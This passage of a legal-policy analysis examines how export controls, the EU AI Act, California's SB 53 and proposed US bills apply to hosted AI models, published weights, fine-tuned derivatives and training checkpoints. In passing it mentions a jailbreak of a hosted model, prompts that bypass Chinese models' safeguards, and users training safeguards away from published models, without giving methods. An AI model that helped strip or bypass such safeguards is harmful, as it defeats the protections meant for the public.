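Finally, the government could argue that the model as a whole is technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so its drafters could not have had systems like Fable in mind. According to the firm, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A court might accept the classification, which would bring Fable within the department's jurisdiction but would not show that a user had received it. The encryption programs in the 2014 opinion were also controlled items, and they stayed on their server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability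 rather than possession of technology".

Under the current EAR, the government has a weak case that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export, but a reasonable case that particular answers can be exports. Harvard Law Review also suggests that the exclusion for published items might have protected Anthropic. That seems doubtful for Fable's weights, because the public could not download them.

### Employees and cloud hosts

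Unlike a customer, an engineer who opens, copies or studies the weights has received the model itself. If the weights are technology, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a release. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and says that controlling them would not affect ordinary users but would bar some of the researchers Anthropic might need to fix the security problem. A foreign employee in sales who only types questions into the model is legally in the same position as a customer.

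The June order did not account for this difference and covered every foreign employee until the second letter exempted them. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule exempted permanent staff, so it was less strict towards the people with the most sensitive access.

Cloud hosts such as Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, don't need to look at the weights they hold. In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintain its systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). This followed from the 2009 opinion, which treated the customer, not the host, as the possible exporter. That reasoning would apply less clearly to a host's administrator who opened a customer's weight files.

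The customer remains responsible for where its files go. If Anthropic copied its weights to a rented server in Dublin, that would be an export because it would send an item out of the country, regardless of whether exchanging prompts and replies with a hosted model also counts as one.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), some of the company's developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied directly to its use of Fable. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

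Legion says that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the department exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. Without that protection, sanctions law would be a natural alternative to the EAR. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

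By early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal. The withdrawal on 30 June gave Legion most of what it had asked for, and the government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that the department might do the same again. Kessler's testimony would support that argument, since he told Congress that BIS still has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

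Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. American Action Forum describes it as a response to foreign companies that rented AI chips through the cloud when they could not buy them. The bill's wording could also reach hosted models, if a model is an item subject to the EAR.

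Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of how the House understood the law, but it isn't conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and one chamber alone cannot change the meaning of an existing statute.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Five months later, BIS wrote a general rule about remote use that places the licence requirement on chips. New section 744.24 of the EAR applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim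 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit, which makes it harder to stay under it by dividing a customer's work between buildings. The rule can also apply to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

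BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The licence is for the chips, which are physically shipped, so BIS does not have to prove that a remote customer has received anything. The rule measures computing power and does not name any model. It also uses the location of a company's headquarters, which a data centre can usually check more easily than each user's citizenship, so a Chinese engineer employed by a French company does not count towards the threshold.

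### Stopping a hosted model

Access to a hosted model is far easier to stop than access to a published one. Lutnick wrote to one company about two named products, and both were unavailable by the end of the evening. Officials did not have to identify a file, trace models derived from it or find out who had copied it.

The order also unintentionally cut off access for American citizens, to whom the licence requirement did not apply, and for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. CEPA argues that the order, which was intended to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them.

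With more notice, Anthropic could have asked its users for passports. That would have worked reasonably well for individual subscribers, but many prompts come from other companies' software. Mondaq points out that a business might have to control access through internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes data to the model. Legion is an example of the problem, because the account belonged to an American company and some of the people behind it were in Canada. Someone could also evade a nationality check by borrowing an American's account or buying access from a reseller. The provider's logs might show which account sent a prompt and what the model answered, which is better evidence than investigators usually get from a copied file, but they would not show who was typing.

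The order named two products, which made it easy to apply but also easy to get around. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the error message that ended Willison's test recommended one of them. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, could do what the jailbreak had supposedly unlocked. If that was right, the order did little to keep those capabilities from foreign hackers.

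The order worked quickly because Anthropic complied within hours, even though it called the order disproportionate. The company negotiated instead of suing, and one of its customers sued. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Other developers may also cooperate rather than risk criminal penalties over a legal question that no court has answered.

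## Making weights public

Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but no company can recall weights it has published. A law on publication therefore has to apply mainly before or at the first upload. Meta's attempt to recover its LLaMA models in 2023 shows how little a developer can do afterwards.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to each other, so there is no central server to switch off. The four models together took up about 235 GB at 16 bits per weight.

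Other people soon copied the files to Hugging Face, which removed them after Meta complained on 6 March. Two weeks later Meta sent a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That law protects websites from copyright claims over users' uploads if they promptly remove material the copyright owner complains about. Meta wanted GitHub to remove a short script that downloaded the weights from another address but contained none of them. GitHub removed the script the next day.

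Companies with legal departments complied with the notices, but the notices had no effect on the torrent. On 10 March a programmer published the first version of llama.cpp, which ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA model. Meta itself published the next generation, Llama 2, in July.

To send a copyright notice, Meta had to claim that it owned a copyright in the weights. The claim was untested, and it was open to question because American copyright protects human authorship and a training process had produced the weights. The claim succeeded because the websites had no reason to dispute it.

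### What the first upload triggers in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's main duties begin when it places a general-purpose model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can do this by uploading the model to a public repository, selling access through an API, copying it onto a customer's machines, or building it into a chatbot or phone app. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people. The Act therefore treats publishing weights and hosting them as the same event, even though a developer can shut down a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

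A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not write the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it allows only research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for such permission.

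The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. Because this duty depends on training, not release, the Commission may hear about a model before anyone can download it. Developers must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the security duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, since public weights no longer need protection from theft.

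Under Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 frontier AI statute, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition covers both hosting a model and publishing its weights. By the time of deployment, the developer must have published a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the larger developers must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

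The table applies the two laws to a commercial model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, whose developer is a large company.

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer posts the weights | It places the model on the market and owes the duties for systemic risk. It needs no approval. | It deploys the model and must have its report ready. It needs no approval. |
| The developer deletes its upload a month later | It must still report serious incidents. The Commission can order a withdrawal or recall. | It must still report critical safety incidents. |
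| A stranger re-posts the same file | This is not a first making available, and the stranger is not the provider. | The stranger did not train the model and owes nothing. |
| A thief posts weights that the developer had kept secret | Arguably nobody has placed the model on the market. | The developer has not deployed it, and must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. |

The Act defines importers and distributors, its categories for people who pass on someone else's product, in terms of AI systems rather than models. A person who re-posts bare weights therefore fits neither category. The power to order a recall comes from product law. A manufacturer can ask customers to send back a faulty kettle, but the developer of a published model usually does not know who has it.

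SB 53 also has a gap for models that are hosted before their weights are made public. It requires a new report for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A company that hosts a model and later posts the same weights has not modified the model, so on a literal reading the company owes no second report, even though the risks are now quite different.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closes that gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan as co-lead. It defines "deploy" almost word for word as California does. But its definition of "substantial modification" includes a significant change in how a model is deployed, "such as" releasing its weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company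 that moved from hosting a model to publishing its weights would usually have to issue a second report.

The bill would not require permission to publish weights. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but officials would have no power to refuse a registration. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the government might not learn of an upload before the public does. It would probably learn sooner about uploads by the very largest developers, because they would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

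The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving a weapon, a crime committed without human oversight, or a loss of control. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The Secretary can limit an order to "particular means or channels of access", and so could forbid a developer to post weights but still let it sell hosted access. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

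Unless it provides otherwise, the order extends to any model made by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging the named model, so a renamed or compressed file is still covered. The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs.

An order binds a much shorter list of people: the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Suppose a developer posts its weights on Monday, a stranger posts a quantized copy on Wednesday, and the Secretary serves an order on Thursday. The quantized copy is a covered model, but the stranger can leave it online because they are working alone. A download site that kept the developer's page up after receiving the order would be in a weaker position, since it would be helping the developer distribute the model.

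The first developer would not be responsible under the bill for what the stranger did on Wednesday, but it would have to consider such misuse beforehand, because a catastrophic risk can arise from its own decision to deploy. The July text creates no right to sue developers for harm, and it does not change the states' general liability law. Once copies have spread, the developer might have grounds to get the order lifted. The Secretary must rescind an order if the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that putting one more copy online adds nothing to the danger.

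The bill would also have changed the dispute over Fable, because it makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter would have been unenforceable if it was based on that risk. The Commerce Department would probably have answered that the letter was based on foreign military intelligence.

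### The other federal proposals

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the newer ones go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The three sponsors promised safety frameworks, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", while leaving states free to adopt stricter rules.

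A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If posting weights counts as external deployment, as it does in California, a developer could post them only after the model passed the tests, which comes close to needing permission.

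The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It is easy to tell whose model acted if the model is hosted. If a stranger has fine-tuned a published model, a court would have to decide whether it is still the developer's and whether the action was unintended by the developer, the stranger or both. Holding the first developer responsible for every model derived from theirs would make open publication very hard to insure, while ending responsibility at the first modification would let people escape it with a trivial change. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately.

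Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, is the clearest example of a permission requirement. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, similarly claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June fits that description, but GPT-5.6 was a hosted model, and none of this is a legal rule on weights.

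Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's name on it. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. That description also fits the July text, which directed officials to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks but let each developer choose its own risk thresholds.

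Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the bill might let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. A duty of care could matter a great deal for modified versions, since a careful developer would have to expect someone to remove a published model's safeguards. But the senators had released no text in mid-September, and by the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

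One House bill could restrict publication without mentioning weights. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty on developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Developers can't keep that ability over copies that strangers have downloaded, so the duty, read literally, would forbid publishing any model it covers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. With that limit, the duty no longer blocks publication, but it doesn't cover published copies either.

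### Anthropic's proposals

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on open weights. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, corrects press reports that he had called for a ban. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. He also asked for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

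The second was a draft federal bill that Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block a model under much the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

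Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model alone. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the omission probably matters less than it seems to, because the department's whole case would be about that harm. Hashim claims more broadly that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The July text supports this claim on the power to stop a model, since it lets the Secretary act first and has a court review the order later.

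Whether a court rules before release matters more for weights than for hosted models. If a judge takes three weeks to rule on a hosted model, the public is at risk in the meantime, but the developer can still switch the model off. A developer that intends to publish weights can finish the upload before the first hearing, which makes the case nearly pointless. To prevent this, the department would need to know about the upload in advance and get an emergency injunction.

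Anthropic has since promised changes, as Stanciuc reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim quotes the company's head of federal affairs conceding that its language on overriding state law was "not precise enough".

### The case for and against open weights

The argument for restricting publication starts from the fact that it is irreversible. Mishcon de Reya notes that after publishing a model, a developer cannot revoke a download, limit how fast someone uses the model on their own hardware, or restore safeguards that a user has trained away. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publication therefore has no remedy, whereas withholding a model that turns out to be harmless only delays its release. This gives waiting some value even if the model is probably safe, and more value if nobody has measured the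 model's abilities well.

The value of keeping a model's weights closed depends on what is already public. Someone who wants to misuse a model gains little from a new one that is no better than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The law firm thinks the argument for control becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at hacking. It also expects restrictions to stop mainly the less capable attackers, since a state can train its own model or steal one. It thinks closed weights may delay attacks without changing the long-term outcome. The delay could still be useful if defenders use it to repair software.

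Making weights public also has several benefits. Lawyers and investigators use open weights for material that must not leave their own computers. Security testers use them for authorised attacks that commercial chatbots refuse to help with, even when the client has agreed in writing. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted model without asking them.

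Competition is another benefit. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says Chinese models are cheap because any company with servers can offer them, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Publication also protects users from depending on a single supplier, as Fable's customers did in June.

A restriction on American developers, like an export control on publication, would probably push users towards Chinese models unless it covered only models well ahead of those already public. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights, and cites tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models far more easily than those of American models.

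American policy initially followed the second set of arguments. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now, because it found too little evidence of added risk. Two years later most of the industry still opposed limits. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in support of open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

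Masnick harshly criticizes Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights and would gain if competitors that publish theirs disappeared. Nvidia has an interest too, because it sells chips to people who run models, but neither company's interest settles the question.

The practical disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models regularly, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Anthropic wants testing for models above a capability threshold. Both proposals would allow the release of most models and withhold some. They still need to agree on who sets the threshold and whether to exempt small developers. An exemption would address the complaint about cost, but a dangerous model can't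 be recalled once published, whether the company that published it is small or large.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule that requires people to get permission before publishing is called a prior restraint, and courts are very reluctant to allow one under the First Amendment. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs, which the government once restricted under the same export regulations it used against Fable.

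Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to post the source code of an encryption method he had written, which required a government licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech, and that it gave officials too much discretion. They limited the ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code is also protected. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no new ruling on the question followed, so *Bernstein* is persuasive but not binding.

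Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. It added that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what code does when a computer runs it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that a program can be speech, even in object code. But it upheld an order against posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the law targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. Such a law must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The script that Meta got GitHub to remove only fetched files from elsewhere,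 so it resembles Corley's links more than his program.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger* applies poorly to weights. Bernstein wrote his code for other people to read, whereas a training process sets a model's weights, and nobody can learn an idea by reading 70 billion numbers. Some researchers examine weights with special software to work out how a model operates, but they are studying an object more than receiving a message from its author. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

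The opposite view, that weights are speech, has some support. The Supreme Court held in 2011, in a case about pharmacies' prescription records, that creating and sharing information is speech, and a developer could argue that a weight file is information about language. *Corley* supports this argument because it did not require a program to be easy for humans to read. But in February 2026 the Third Circuit, in a case about computer files for printing guns, refused to treat all code as speech and asked whether the particular code expressed anything.

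These cases also affect what a law should regulate. A published model usually comes with code that defines its architecture and a paper that explains it, and both are much closer to Bernstein's program than the weights are. A law that restricted "models" in a sense that included the architecture would therefore be harder to defend than one that restricted only the weight files and left the code and paper free. This may partly explain why Mark and Scher, despite their view of weights, treat a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

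No court has decided the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that Congress need not wait for an answer, because any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections whatever the answer is. The standard model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to forbid a film, to go to court itself and prove its case. A judge then had to rule promptly.

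A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would need these features most, since a developer could not publish anything until officials agreed. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers publish by default, but its emergency orders would be vulnerable if weights are speech. A provisional order can last 45 days, and meanwhile courts may hear only claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer has to sue, and the judge applies a standard that favours the government.

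Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman* because it requires the government to go to court first, which is the feature safety advocates disliked. A statute could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to give notice before posting the weights of a model above some threshold and then wait a fixed number of days. They could then publish unless the government had asked a judge to stop them, in which case the weights would stay private while the judge decided.

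## Fine-tuned models, checkpoints and compute thresholds

Developers keep training their models after release, and other people fine-tune copies they download. The law can treat a changed model as the same model, as a new version that its developer must report on again, or as a new model for which the person who changed it is responsible. California and the EU both use training compute to decide, but they count it differently.

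### Three ways of counting

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The statute, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by counting each stage of training separately.

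A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold. A company that plans a run above the threshold is therefore covered from the day training starts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue set their own test for when a changed model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report, and they must explain that test in their safety frameworks.

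The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as the provider of the changed model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute an indication of such a change.

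For ordinary language models, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. When a modifier trains the same weights further, the ratio of new compute to original compute therefore depends roughly on the token counts alone. Someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the one-third threshold after training it on about 5 trillion more. The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would be equally strict for people who modify small models and people who modify large ones.

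If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

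The new provider's duties, such as documenting the new training data, usually cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

The Commission counts everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission's draft of April 2025 would have applied the one-third rule to original providers as well, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025). Under the final text, a developer can double the compute used to train its own model and still have the same model in law. The developer is already responsible for that model, though, and has to keep its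 documents and risk assessments up to date.

The vetoed SB 1047 took a third approach by explicitly covering derivatives and requiring the first developer to take precautions for them. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill calculated both costs at average market rates for cloud computing, so a company could not stay under the thresholds by using its own cheaper chips.

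A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy altered after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The first developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives would cause mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

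### One base model and three modifiers

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Three unrelated modifiers then fine-tune it, using 10^21, 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations.

In its worked examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed, or about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the base model would cost about $225 million, the smallest modification about $1,100, the middle one $34 million and the largest $90 million.

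| Operations added | SB 53, if only the modifier's own compute counts | SB 53, if the base training counts too | EU, base figure known | EU, base figure unknown | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| 3 × 10^25 | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible | Unclear at exactly this figure |
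| 8 × 10^25 | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible, because the cost exceeds $10 million |

SB 53 needs two columns because its definitions can be read in two ways. If the count includes the base model's training, all three modified models exceed 10^26 operations and are frontier models. Whether the modifiers are frontier developers depends on how much computing power each "person has used". The natural reading counts only that person's own computing power, so none of the three qualifies. The other reading uses the total for a frontier model, which includes "the original training run" no matter who paid for it, so someone who spent $1,100 would be a frontier developer.

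The first reading is probably right. The legislature said in the statute's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the second reading would require hobbyists to publish reports. But under the first reading, whoever makes the $90 million modification is not responsible for it. The base developer has reported on its own model, and nothing in the statute clearly requires it to assess a stranger's changes to a copy.

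In the EU, the threshold for modifying this base model is a third of 2 × 10^26, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Only the largest modifier crosses it. If the base developer has kept its figure secret and nobody can estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 and the middle modifier crosses it too. The middle modifier would then take on a full set of systemic-risk duties, so it has a good reason to produce an estimate.

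The error allowed in compute estimates can also affect whether a modifier crosses the threshold. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If the largest modifier estimated the base model's compute at 2.6 × 10^26, the true figure would be within that margin, but the threshold would rise to 8.7 × 10^25 and the modifier would fall below it.

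SB 1047's definitions conflicted when a model was fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning "equal to or greater than" that figure made a new covered model, while fine-tuning "not exceeding" it made a derivative, so the resulting model was both. The bill also defined a developer as someone who used more than that amount, so the person who fine-tuned the model would have made a new covered model without becoming its developer. No real training run lands exactly on the figure, but the mismatch shows how easily a drafter can write definitions that conflict.

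The $10 million condition caused a more serious problem. Read literally, it applied to derivatives as well as new models, so the $1,100 modification counted as neither. It could not be an unmodified copy, and the category for other alterations excluded fine-tuning. The first developer would have been responsible for it only if someone had combined it with other software, though this happens to almost any model people use. The first developer also had no way of knowing how much a stranger had spent on fine-tuning.

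The $100 million condition would have narrowed the bill over time. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so a modest fall in prices would have exempted models just above the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis written soon after the veto, notes that a regulator could have updated the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

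### Splitting the work

A threshold that counts only each developer's own training compute gives developers a reason to split the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and an unrelated company takes the weights and adds 0.3 × 10^26. The final model has been trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but on the more natural reading of SB 53 neither company is a frontier developer. The EU rule handles this case better, because the second company becomes a provider by adding 37.5 percent of the original compute.

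The EU rule has its own weakness when several modifiers work in sequence. Suppose one modifier adds 6 × 10^25 operations to the earlier base model of 2 × 10^26, and another then adds the same amount. Together they have added 60 percent, but neither has reached the one-third threshold. The second modifier's threshold might even be higher, if the "original model" is the one it received. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not say whether one modifier's successive changes add up. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

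It is also unclear who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick thinks the original provider is implicitly responsible, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. A company that licenses its model to a few customers can require reports and audits by contract. A company that publishes its weights cannot easily do that, and it could lose the exemption for open-source models if it imposes too many conditions.

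Some developers offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers submit training data over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. If the developer has, the one-third rule does not apply.

### Checkpoints

A long training run produces many checkpoints, and the early ones may be below a compute threshold that the finished model will cross. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and saves a checkpoint at 0.8 × 10^26. Anyone who obtains that file gets the result of two fifths of the planned training without having to run it.

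Under SB 53, a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer. A checkpoint saved before training passes that threshold is not yet a frontier model, because the definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than that amount.

The difference affects several duties. A developer must issue a report when it deploys a frontier model, so it could publish the checkpoint without one. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased "model weights", but the statute defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model". Read literally, that definition leaves the checkpoint outside the security duty until training passes the threshold. If someone stole the checkpoint before then, the developer would not have to report it as a theft of frontier model weights, even if someone died as a result. A court might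 avoid this result by treating the checkpoint as part of developing a frontier model, but the definitions do not make that easy.

A developer's intentions can also change during training. If it stops early because the model is already good enough, it no longer intends to use 10^26 operations and can publish what it has. A developer that always meant to continue could falsely claim to have stopped for the same reason. Investigators would look for evidence in chip reservations, budgets and internal plans, since the checkpoint does not record how long the run was supposed to last.

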